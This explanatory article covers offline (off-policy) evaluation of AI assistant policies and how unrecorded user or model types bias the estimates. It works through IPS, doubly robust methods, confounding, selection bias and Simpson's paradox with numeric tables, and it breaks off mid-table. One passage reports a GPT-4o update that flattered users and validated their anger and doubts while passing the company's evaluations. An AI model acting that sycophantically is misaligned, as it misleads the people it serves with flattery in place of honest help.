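# How hidden differences between users or agents mislead offline evaluation of AI policies

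## Logged data, policies and off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. Web companies use it to compare ways of choosing advertisements or news items, medical researchers use similar methods to study treatment rules, and AI developers have begun to apply it to language models and software agents. The result is an average over many people or programs, some of which may respond to the same action in opposite ways. If the records omit the trait that distinguishes them, the average can mislead whoever decides on deployment.

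A company's AI assistant might answer a question directly or first call a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code. A policy is a rule that chooses between these two actions based on the context, meaning what the assistant observes, such as the wording of the question. The choice can be random. For example, a policy might call the tool with probability 0.8 if the question needs a calculation and with probability 0.2 if it does not. The logging policy is the one that ran while the company collected its records. Each record holds the context, the action and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer solved the user's problem and 0 if it did not. The company wants to know what would happen under a different policy, called the target policy, which here always calls the tool. The value of a policy is the average outcome it would produce over the whole population. Since outcomes are 0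 or 1, the value here is a success rate.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a language-model health coach used by seven students. The coach could search the web, execute code, send email or use no tool. The researchers used its logs to compare policies it had never followed, including one that always calls a tool and one that never does.

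Such comparisons are hard because the log contains only the reward of the chosen action in each round (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*). If the target policy would have called the tool where the assistant answered directly, the log has no outcome for that call.

### Potential outcomes and effects

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what would have happened under the action not taken. Y(tool) is the outcome a particular user would have if the assistant called the tool, and Y(direct) is the outcome the same user would have if it answered directly. The individual effect of the tool is the difference Y(tool) − Y(direct). If 0 is failure and 1 is success, the effect is +1 when the tool turns a failure into a success, 0 when it makes no difference, and −1 when it turns a success into a failure.

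Nobody can observe an individual effect, because each user receives only one of the two actions at a given moment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend the same year on the standard one. Anyone can flick a light switch on and off and see both results, but comparing them shows the switch's effect only if we assume that nothing else changed between the two flicks. That assumption is more reasonable for a software agent that an engineer can reset to an earlier state than for the fourth grader or a person who has already read the direct answer.

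Averages are within reach. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean individual effect over the population:

ATE = E[Y(tool) − Y(direct)] = E[Y(tool)] − E[Y(direct)]

Here E stands for the average over everyone. The right-hand side needs only two averages, which can come from different people. It also equals the value of the "always tool" policy minus the value of the "always direct" policy, so questions about effects are often also questions about policies. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same difference among people who share recorded traits x, written E[Y(tool) − Y(direct) | X = x]. An example is the effect among users who ask for a calculation. A CATE is still an average, so two users with identical records can have opposite individual effects.

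### Inverse propensity scoring, worked on ten records

Averaging the outcomes of the logged tool calls gives a biased estimate of the value of "always tool" when the logging policy called the tool more often for some questions than for others. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a router, a program that passes each query to one of several language models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, the raw averages can make that model look worse.

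Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects the proportions. The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action. Let π be the target policy, π₀ the logging policy and p(x) the share of users with context x. The method follows from multiplying and dividing by π₀:

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) E[Y|x,a] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · E[Y|x,a]

The last expression is an average over the logged data, with each outcome multiplied by the weight w = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x). The IPS estimate is therefore the sum of weight times outcome, divided by the number of records. Horvitz and Thompson introduced such weights in 1952 for surveys that sample people with unequal probabilities. The same reasoning applies here, because a record of a rare choice must represent all the similar users who got the common one.

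To evaluate the "always tool" policy on ten records from the assistant, we weight each logged tool call by 1 divided by its propensity and each logged direct answer by 0.

| Record | Question | Logged action | Propensity | Outcome | Weight | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calculation | tool | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | calculation | tool | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | calculation | tool | 0.8 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
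| 4 | calculation | direct | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | calculation | tool | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | other | direct | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | other | tool | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | other | direct | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | other | direct | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | other | tool | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8.75, so the IPS estimate is 0.875. The raw average of the six tool calls is 0.67. Most of the IPS estimate comes from record 7, which suggests that the estimate may be unreliable with a log this short. If the tool call in record 10 had also succeeded, the estimate would have been 1.375, which is impossible because a success rate can't exceed 1.

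### What self-normalised and doubly robust estimators repair

IPS is right on average over many logs, but it can be far off in any one log. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, trace part of this error to the weights. The weights have an expected average of 1, but in the table they sum to 15 over ten records, because the logging policy happened to give the tool to two of the five "other" questions when on average it does so for one in five. The self-normalised estimator (SNIPS) divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives 8.75 / 15 = 0.58.

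The result is a weighted average of observed outcomes, so it always stays within their range. Adding a constant to every score also changes the result by that constant. If the company scored failures as 1 and successes as 2, SNIPS would rise by exactly 1, whereas IPS on these ten records would rise by 1.5. But SNIPS has a small bias in short logs, which vanishes as the log grows.

The two estimators can give very different results on real data. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) describes a teaching system whose policy changed a great deal over its rounds of use. The IPS estimate of the final policy's value was below the reference figure of 1.981, and the SNIPS estimate was above it. In the early rounds, the system had assigned much easier exercises that the final policy would rarely choose, so those records had tiny weights. IPS still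 counted them in its denominator. They barely affected the SNIPS estimate, which depended mostly on the late rounds, where rewards were high.

A different approach, the direct method, skips weights. The analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome of each action in each context and averages its predictions under the target policy. This gives steadier numbers, but they inherit every error in the model. The doubly robust estimator starts from those predictions and uses the weights only to correct them:

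V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ predicted outcome under π for record i + wᵢ × (actual outcomeᵢ − predicted outcomeᵢ) ]

Suppose a model from earlier data predicts that tool calls succeed 80% of the time on calculations and 60% on other questions. Over the ten records, the average prediction for "always tool" is 0.70. The weighted prediction errors sum to −1.25, which lowers the estimate by 0.125, to 0.575. Dudík and colleagues show that this doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the outcome model or the propensities are accurate. It also usually varies less than IPS, because the large weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole outcomes. However, it can still exceed 1. If record 10 had been a success, the estimate would have been 1.075.

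All of these estimators treat a record as a single decision. When one choice in a conversation affects the next, analysts also use methods such as fitted Q-evaluation, which works out the value of each step from the estimated value of the next step.

### Three assumptions

More data makes an estimate more precise, but the data may still be unable to answer the question. A quantity is identified if only one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions. Frauen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an automated judge that favours long answers. If no unbiased human ratings exist, scoring more answers with that judge only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The value of a target policy is identified under three assumptions, which the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes as "often heroic" outside of experiments.

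The log must contain every common cause of action and outcome. This holds by construction if the assistant's own code drew each action at random, with probabilities that depended only on recorded context. It is doubtful when people influenced the choice. For example, users may press a "search the web" button because they know their question is hard, but the log does not record what they knew. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) notes that clinicians act on what they see and hear at the bedside, little of which reaches the electronic record, and that automated policies at technology firms also depend on features the firms do not log. Doubly robust estimators do not solve this problem, because the outcome model and the propensities both omit the unrecorded cause.

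This assumption is the easiest for analysts to overlook. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, observe that practitioners usually control their own logging policy and so leave the assumption unstated. They add that nobody can test it without additional tools or data. When propensities come from a fitted model, as in the health coach study, the estimate depends on that model including every confounder.

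Overlap means that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, in each context where the target policy might take it. If the logging policy always answers "other" questions directly, the log has no evidence about tool calls on those questions, and reweighting the data can't supply it. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that overlap fails whenever the logging policy is deterministic or an action is new. In practice, a company has to keep some randomness in its live system if it wants to use the log to evaluate other policies later.

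This is feasible for a choice between two actions, but much harder when the "action" is a whole text. A language model produces an answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) explains that the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small differences between two models accumulate. If the target model gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% lower than the logging model did, the weight of that answer falls below 0.007. Xiang and colleagues instead match answers by similarity of meaning, without using these probabilities.

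Finally, consistency requires that an action in the log be the same action after deployment. For example, "called the tool" has to refer to the same tool. If the company has since replaced its search index or shortened the time limit for code, the logged outcomes come from an action that no longer exists. An evaluator can't detect this change from the weights, but the engineers may well know about it.

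### Offline estimates and A/B tests

A company can instead test the new policy directly in an A/B test, assigning users at random to the old or the new version and comparing the results. Because assignment doesn't depend on users' traits, recorded and unrecorded differences balance out between the two groups, apart from chance. Overlap also holds by design, and each propensity is known, for example 0.5. A usage log generally lacks these guarantees. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes readers who like concise prose, choose a language model known for it and then rate it highly. The ratings then reflect who chose the model as well as how good it is. In the paper's analysis, a small randomised experiment, combined with replaying the models on stored inputs, is enough to identify each model's value under stated conditions, and the large log only reduces estimation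 error.

Organisations still begin offline because live tests take time and require real users, and a team may have dozens of candidate policies. Some candidates are also dangerous to try. Namkoong and colleagues, for example, work with policies for treating sepsis, which need checking before any patient is exposed to them. For language models, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that developers can generate new answers cheaply but expert grading is expensive, so old human labels are worth reusing.

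The usual compromise is to screen policies offline and confirm the results live. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) compared policies for an online tutoring system on held-out practice sessions before a live A/B evaluation. Live tests can also provide data for offline evaluation. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) uses records of finished A/B tests, where the propensities are known, to rank more personalised policies that nobody has yet deployed.

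An AI policy can pass both offline evaluation and an A/B test and still behave badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that did well in offline evaluations on test datasets, and then in a small A/B test that relied on aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings. The company began to withdraw the update within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI attributed the failure to checks that did not measure this behaviour. Hidden differences between users are a separate problem, which randomisation only partly solves. A well-run A/B test gives the correct average effect, but the average alone does not show whether the new policy helps half the users and harms the other half.

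A hidden type is an unrecorded trait that changes how a user or agent responds to an action. It may or may not have influenced which action the logging policy chose. The question is how hidden types affect the estimated policy value, the ATE and the CATE.

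## Four ways a hidden type can distort a log

How much a hidden type distorts an estimate depends on what the type affects. It may change only how well each action works. It may also have influenced which action the logging policy chose, or whether a user's outcome reached the log. And it may last throughout a conversation, so that the result of one answer helps predict the result of the next.

These distortions have different consequences. If the type only changes the effect of an action, the average from a randomised log is correct but doesn't show how the effect differs between types. The average is wrong if the type influenced the logged action or affected who appears in the log.

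The difference is easy to calculate in an invented example. The assistant from the previous section can answer a question directly or call a web search tool. Half its users (type P) want current facts, and the other half (type Q) want a short explanation, which search results tend to clutter. Both types ask similar questions, so the log doesn't show which type a user is.

| Type | Share of users | Success with direct answer | Success with tool | Effect of tool |
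|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| All users | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

### The type changes only the effect

Suppose the assistant tossed a fair coin to choose each action. In a causal diagram, where an arrow runs from each cause to what it affects, this looks like:

action → outcome ← type

No arrow connects the type to the action, because the coin flip did not depend on the type. Standard diagrams have no symbol for a trait that changes the effect of an action. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* shows such a trait informally, with a dotted arrow from the trait to the arrow between treatment and outcome.

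Both actions score 0.60 in this log, so the tool looks neutral. The estimated ATE of zero is correct. The estimated CATE is also correct, as are the estimated values of "always tool", "always direct" and any other policy that uses only recorded context. For example, if 60% of phone users were type P, the log would show a 6-point gain from the tool among phone users, which is their true average gain.

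But the tool raises the success rate by 30 points for P users and lowers it by 30 points for Q users. A policy that gave each type its better action would succeed 75% of the time, but the company can't evaluate that policy from a log that doesn't record types. The averages also depend on the mix of users. If Q users grew to 70% of the population, the tool would succeed 52% of the time and direct answers 64%.

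Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes an A/B test in which half of the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. Kallus argues that a zero average effect therefore doesn't show that a change is harmless, and that even a randomised experiment usually gives only bounds on the number of people harmed.

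### The type also influenced the logged action

Now replace the coin with a button that lets users request a web search. P users know that they need current facts and press it 80% of the time. Q users press it 20% of the time. The diagram gains an arrow from the type to the action:

action ← type → outcome, with action → outcome as before

In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe this structure as an open "backdoor" path. It links the action to the outcome through their common cause, so the two would be associated even if the action had no effect, which is called confounding.

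With 1,000 users, the log would contain these counts on average, except that the company would see only the bottom row:

| Type | Tool calls | Successes | Direct answers | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 320 | 100 | 50 |
| Q | 100 | 40 | 400 | 280 |
| All users | 500 | 360 | 500 | 330 |

The tool scores 0.72, direct answers 0.66 and the current system 0.69. From these scores, removing the button and always using the tool might appear to add 3 points, but it would lower the success rate by 9 points, to 0.60. P users would gain 6 points, from 0.74 to 0.80, and Q users would lose 24, from 0.64 to 0.40. Always answering directly would also lower the success rate to 0.60. The current system beats both fixed rules because users know something about their own needs that the company doesn't.

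Only the 0.69 is correct, because it is a plain average of what happened under the current policy. The estimated ATE is 0.06 instead of zero, and the estimated values of both fixed policies are too high. An estimated CATE is also wrong unless the recorded traits account for the difference in who pressed the button.

Inverse propensity scoring doesn't help if the analyst has to estimate the propensities from this log. Half the users got the tool, so the estimated propensity is 0.5 for everyone. Each successful tool call therefore counts twice, and the result is again 0.72. The true propensities would give (320 / 0.8 + 40 / 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.60, but the analyst can't calculate those propensities without knowing the types.

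The usual checks don't reveal the mistake either. One is whether the weights average 1, and this log passes because 500 records have a weight of 2 and 500 have a weight of 0. Jeunen and London prove that, in general, the weights average 1 when analysts estimate propensities from action frequencies and leave out the hidden cause. The self-normalised estimator divides by that average, so it has the same bias.

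In a simulation of two million records from a recommender with two items, one item always satisfied a niche group and never satisfied anyone else, while the other satisfied 70% of all users. The niche group made up at most half the users, so the second item was better overall. But when the logging policy mostly gave each group its preferred item, the estimate ranked the niche item first. The ranking was correct only when the logging policy was close enough to random.

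Even without opposite effects, a log is confounded if one option gets harder questions and the log doesn't record how hard they are, as with the router in the previous section.

### Unrecorded versions of a software agent

A program can also have a hidden type. Suppose the company's assistant passes tasks to a language model hosted by another firm, and the policy decides whether to give that model a search tool. The log records the model's public name but not its version or the date. In the first month, the name refers to version P, which does better with the tool. The provider then replaces P with version Q, which does better without it. To save money, the company cuts its use of the tool from 80% of tasks to 20% at the same time.

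If both months have the same number of tasks, the pooled log has the proportions in the table above. Nobody looked at the version when choosing the action, but the two changed at the same time, so the tool again scores 0.72. The consequences are worse than with human users because only version Q is still running, so "always tool" would now succeed 40% of the time. If the company had kept the dates, it could have compared the actions within each month and found that the tool's effect had reversed.

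Public model names do cover many configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. The responses included a "fingerprint", a code that, according to OpenAI's documentation, identifies the configuration that served the request. Each name, including dated names that researchers commonly treat as fixed versions, returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of the responses to any name. But a new fingerprint doesn't prove that the model behaved differently, since it may reflect a change of hardware or serving software.

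Some evidence suggests that behaviour changes too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It tested the same OpenAI model name twice, two months apart, and found a complete reversal in behaviour. The name ended in "latest", so users could expect the model behind it to change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

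These studies compared how models behaved at different times. They didn't test whether the benefit of an action such as a tool call changed between versions, so they don't demonstrate a reversal like the one in the example, though it is plausible.

### The type decides who appears in the log

Return to human users and the fair coin, but suppose that the company learns whether an answer succeeded only when a user rates it. P users rate nine times as often as Q users, so 90% of the ratings come from P users. The diagram is:

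action → outcome ← type → rating

The analyst sees only rated cases, where the tool scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 and direct answers score 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. The tool seems 24 points better, although its average effect on all users is zero. The randomisation worked and the propensities are correct, so checking them would not uncover the problem.

The 24 points are a correct average for the people who leave ratings. *Using Negative Control Outcomes* explains that an average effect depends on how the trait that changes the effect is distributed, and that this distribution differs between the selected sample and the whole population. Wijesuriya and colleagues call the resulting error generalisability bias.

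#### Drop-out caused by the action

The action can also affect who appears in the log. Suppose the company now records the outcome of every user who stays to the end of the session. Everyone who gets a direct answer stays, but the tool is slow, and half the Q users who get it leave early, regardless of whether the answer would have helped them. Two arrows now point at the same variable:

action → record ← type

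Such a variable is a collider. The coin made the action independent of the type among all users, but the two are related among those who remain. Of 500 users who get the tool, 250 P users and 125 Q users stay, with 200 and 50 successes respectively. The tool scores 250 / 375 = 0.67 and looks better than direct answers, which score 0.60, because it caused some of the users it served worst to leave.

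Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, distinguish three quantities that an analyst might want here, and in this example they are all different:

- The average effect on the whole population is zero.
- The average effect on the users whose outcomes are in the log is about 4 points, because 500 of them are type P and 375 are type Q.
- The "net treatment difference" is about 7 points. It compares the users who would remain if everyone got the tool with those who would remain if everyone got a direct answer.

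The log gives the net treatment difference, which may be useful even though it isn't the tool's effect on any fixed group of people. Mathur and Shpitser give the example of a company that wants to reduce sick days with a programme that gives staff more control over their work. The programme also affects who stays, and the company may want to know the total change in sick days, including the effect of different people staying. For the assistant, using the net difference to claim that the tool helps users would be misleading.

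#### Ratings that depend on the outcome

Users may also decide whether to leave a rating based on how well the answer worked. If 10% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users leave one, both actions score 0.33 instead of 0.60. The comparison between them happens to remain correct, because both have the same true success rate and the same pattern of response, but both scores are far too low.

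The company can't detect this from the counts alone. Out of every 100 users, 6 leave a positive rating and 12 a negative one. The company would see the same counts if only a third of its answers succeeded and 18% of all users left a rating whatever the result, so the log is compatible with a success rate of either 0.60 or 0.33.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, describe the opposite case, in which people rate only films they enjoy. Comedy and horror might appear equally popular even if many viewers dislike horror and leave no rating. They show that off-policy estimates remain unbiased if the recorded history fully explains who drops out, but can be biased if drop-out also depends on the missing outcome. Analysts can't tell from the observed data which case they have, so they need to know something about how the data came to be missing.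 In hospital data on sepsis, for example, patients who die have shorter records and tend to have worse organ-failure scores, so later records overrepresent healthier patients.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, used a simulation to measure how large the error could be for AI assistants. They treated GPT-4's scores for a public dataset of answers as the truth and modeled users who rated selectively, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The success rate estimated from the average rating was 0.26, while the true rate was 0.62.

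Reweighting the ratings to match each topic's share of all conversations raised the estimate only to 0.38. The same correction was almost exact when the chance of leaving a rating depended on the topic alone. Reweighting by recorded traits works if those traits explain who responds, but it can fail badly if satisfaction also affects who responds.

Morandi and Viswanathan got a closer estimate, 0.55, by adding assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.38 to 0.72. The test also favoured their method, because the typical response rate they assumed for satisfied users, 7%, was the midpoint of the range from which they had drawn the rate in the simulation. A company with real users would need more than its rating counts to justify such assumptions, because the ratio of negative to positive ratings depends on both the quality of the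 answers and who chooses to respond.

#### Recovering the average from what happens next

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses later events to fill in missing outcomes. A patient who feels worse may skip a questionnaire, but the hospital still records the next laboratory results. These results can act as a "shadow variable", which is related to the missing outcome but, once that outcome is taken into account, is unrelated to whether the outcome was recorded.

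For the assistant, the shadow variable might be whether the user asks the same question again. Suppose that, among users who left ratings, 10% asked again after a success and 60% after a failure. The log also shows that 30% of all users asked again, including those who left no rating. If s is the true success rate, then:

0.1s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.3, so s = 0.6

This recovers the correct average without a model of who leaves ratings. It works only if satisfied users who leave a rating repeat a question as often as satisfied users who don't, and the same holds for dissatisfied users. A hidden type could break this assumption too. For example, persistent users may be more likely both to leave a rating and to repeat a question.

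### The type lasts through a sequence of decisions

So far each user has received one answer. In a conversation, the same type affects every outcome:

type → first outcome, type → second outcome, type → third outcome, and so on

A user whose first tool call succeeds is more likely to be type P, so a second call is more likely to succeed. An estimator that uses only the latest question leaves out this information.

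*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "memoryless" hidden traits, which arise afresh at each step, such as an accident during treatment, from "global" ones, which stay fixed for the whole sequence, such as an unrecorded genetic condition. It also proves that fitted Q-evaluation, the step-by-step method mentioned in the previous section, can fail when a hidden trait carries over between steps. In the worst case, even with unlimited data and a logging policy that ignored the hidden trait, a policy's true value grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the estimate grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. Randomising the actions is therefore not enough to protect this method, although it protects the average for a single decision.

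Inverse propensity scoring still gives the right average if it weights each conversation as a whole and the logging policy ignored the type. But the weights for each action multiply, so they can become very large. If a fair coin chose each of ten actions, about one conversation in 1,024 would consist entirely of tool calls, and that conversation would have a weight of 1,024.

When a type stays fixed, the log also contains more evidence of it. Kausik and colleagues show that, if the types behave differently enough and the sequences are long enough, an analyst can group the sequences by type, estimate the policy's value in each group and combine the results.

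## Simpson's paradox and effects that cancel

An analyst who sorts a log by type may find that every group contradicts the total. The tool can look worse than a direct answer in the log as a whole, yet better in each group within it. This is Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who discussed such tables in 1951. Following the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), it occurs when

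P(success | tool, g) ≥ P(success | direct, g) in every group g, but P(success | tool) ≤ P(success | direct)

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. The mirror image, with all the signs turned round, also counts.

The two-type example doesn't meet this definition, because its two effects have opposite signs and cancel. In Simpson's paradox, the effect has the same sign in every group and the opposite sign in the pooled data. Cancellation can happen even in a perfectly randomised trial, but a reversal requires some groups to receive the tool more often than others, which randomisation prevents except by chance.

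Either Simpson's paradox or effects that cancel can produce a pooled difference of zero. In Simpson's example, half the treated patients recovered (20 of 40), and so did half the untreated ones (6 of 12). But treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5). Women recovered less often than men with or without treatment, and they made up most of the treated group, which hid the benefit.

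### The kidney-stone data

A well-known real example of Simpson's paradox comes from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), which counted a treatment as successful if the kidney stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Two of the treatments were open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon reaches the kidney through a small puncture in the skin.

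| Stone size | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than the other treatment on both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, attribute this to doctors' tendency to choose open surgery for severe cases. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the other patients.

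We can correct for this by computing both success rates for the same mix of patients. Small stones made up 51% of the 700 cases, so the adjusted success rate is 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 = 0.83 for open surgery and 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69 = 0.78 for the puncture, the reverse of the unadjusted rates. Inverse propensity scoring gives the same result if the analyst estimates the propensities separately for each stone size.

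The data illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about which operation is better. Each of the three differences in the table is small enough to be due to chance, and doctors may have considered more than the size of the stone when choosing an operation.

### A reversal in an assistant's log

Now suppose that half the assistant's users have easy questions and half have hard ones. The tool raises the success rate from 0.90 to 0.95 for easy questions and from 0.30 to 0.40 for hard ones. Users with hard questions ask for it more often, so the assistant calls it for 80% of hard questions and 20% of easy ones. A log of 1,000 users would contain, on average:

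| Questions | Tool calls | Successes | Direct answers | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 95 | 400 | 360 |
| Hard | 400 | 160 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 500 | 255 | 500 | 390 |

Always using the tool would succeed 67.5% of the time and always answering directly 60%, but the pooled scores are 0.51 for the tool and 0.78 for direct answers. The current system succeeds 64.5% of the time. A company that removed the tool because of the pooled scores would expect its success rate to rise by 13.5 points. Instead, the rate would fall by 4.5 points, and both groups would have lower success rates.

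The 27-point gap in the log has two parts. The tool raised the success rate of the users who received it by 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09, or 9 points. But these users had harder questions. With direct answers they would have succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 78% for the users who got direct answers. Subtracting the tool's 9-point benefit from this 36-point difference leaves the 27-point gap.

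A smaller imbalance can also reverse the result. If the assistant called the tool for a share q of hard questions and 1 − q of easy ones, the tool would score 0.95 − 0.55q and direct answers 0.30 + 0.60q. Direct answers score higher once q exceeds about 0.57.

Reversals are rare in tables of random numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which they occurred in no more than about 3% of tables. This low rate offers little reassurance about AI logs, because users and routers often deliberately send hard cases to the stronger option.

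### Evidence from recommenders and language models

A recommender's log has a similar weakness, since people mostly rate what the system has shown them. Jadidinejad and colleagues studied this with four public datasets: MovieLens and Netflix (film ratings), Yahoo! (music ratings), and Coat (a simulated online coat shop). For Yahoo! and Coat, some users had also rated randomly chosen items. The researchers trained 104 recommendation models on the ordinary ratings and checked whether offline evaluation ranked the models in the same order as the random ratings did.

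The standard method scores each model on held-out ordinary ratings. The stratified method first estimates how likely the deployed system was to show each item, based on how many interactions the item received. It then scores each model separately on items shown often and items shown rarely, and averages the model's two scores, weighted by the number of ratings in each group.

In the Yahoo! data, the heavily shown group was five of the 1,000 songs, which had 8% of the ratings. Because of these songs, the standard method ranked one model above another, by 0.270 to 0.266 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On the other 995 songs, the second model led by 0.250 to 0.218. The second model also came first under the stratified method and on the random ratings.

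Across all 104 models, the researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Stratifying raised tau from 0.622 to 0.710 on Yahoo!, a gain of 14%, and from 0.202 to 0.283 on Coat, a gain of 40%. Agreement on Coat was still poor despite the larger percentage gain. When the score covered only the top 10 or 20 songs in each ranking on Yahoo!, stratifying made no significant difference.

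The confounder in this study is item exposure, not user type. The researchers assumed that the deployed system was equally likely to show a given item to every user, because public datasets contain little information about users. Their method therefore can't correct for a system that shows a niche item mainly to the people who like it. The example isn't strictly a reversal, because the first model was better on the five popular songs.

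Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) also use the term loosely in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They trained three small open language models to avoid gender bias, then tested them for other biases. Half the multiple-choice questions were ambiguous, so the right answer was that nobody could tell. For example, a question might ask which of two preschool teachers is good after saying only that one is a man and the other a woman. The other half gave enough information to answer.

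Over all questions, accuracy rose for every kind of bias in all three models. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, it fell in all three:

| Model | All appearance questions | Ambiguous only | Clear only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

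Paraschou and colleagues connect this result with Simpson's paradox, but it is partial cancellation, because accuracy rose on one group of questions and fell on the other. The overall gains are correct for a test in which half the questions are ambiguous, but they might not hold in use. With Mistral's figures, the training would lower overall accuracy if more than about 70% of real questions were ambiguous.

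### When to split the data

These cases might suggest that smaller groups always give a truer answer. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that the numbers alone can't show whether to split the data or pool it. One of Pearl's examples has 80 patients, half of whom took a drug:

| Group | Recovered with drug | Recovered without drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
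| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Here we should split the data by sex, because the drug doesn't change anyone's sex, and men were both more likely to take it and more likely to recover anyway. With equal numbers of men and women, the adjusted recovery rates are 40% with the drug and 50% without it, so the drug makes recovery less likely.

But suppose the two rows were patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would then remove part of the drug's benefit. If nothing else influenced who took the drug, the pooled figures are right and the drug helps. The counts are the same in both cases, so choosing between the pooled and separate figures requires knowing what causes what.

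Pearl turns this into a rule, the back-door criterion. Splitting by a trait gives the correct effect if the action doesn't influence the trait and the trait blocks every path between action and outcome in the causal diagram that has an arrow into the action. Question difficulty meets both conditions in the assistant's log.

The rule also explains why reversals seem impossible. Pearl proves that an action that raises the chance of success in every group must raise it overall, provided that it doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. People mistakenly extend this correct intuition about actions to logs, where the users who got the tool may differ from those who didn't.

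#### Conversation length

A company might split its results by conversation length, reasoning that long conversations are harder. Suppose it randomly assigns 400 users to the old policy and 400 similar users to a new one, which resolves some moderately difficult questions more quickly:

| Users in each group | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
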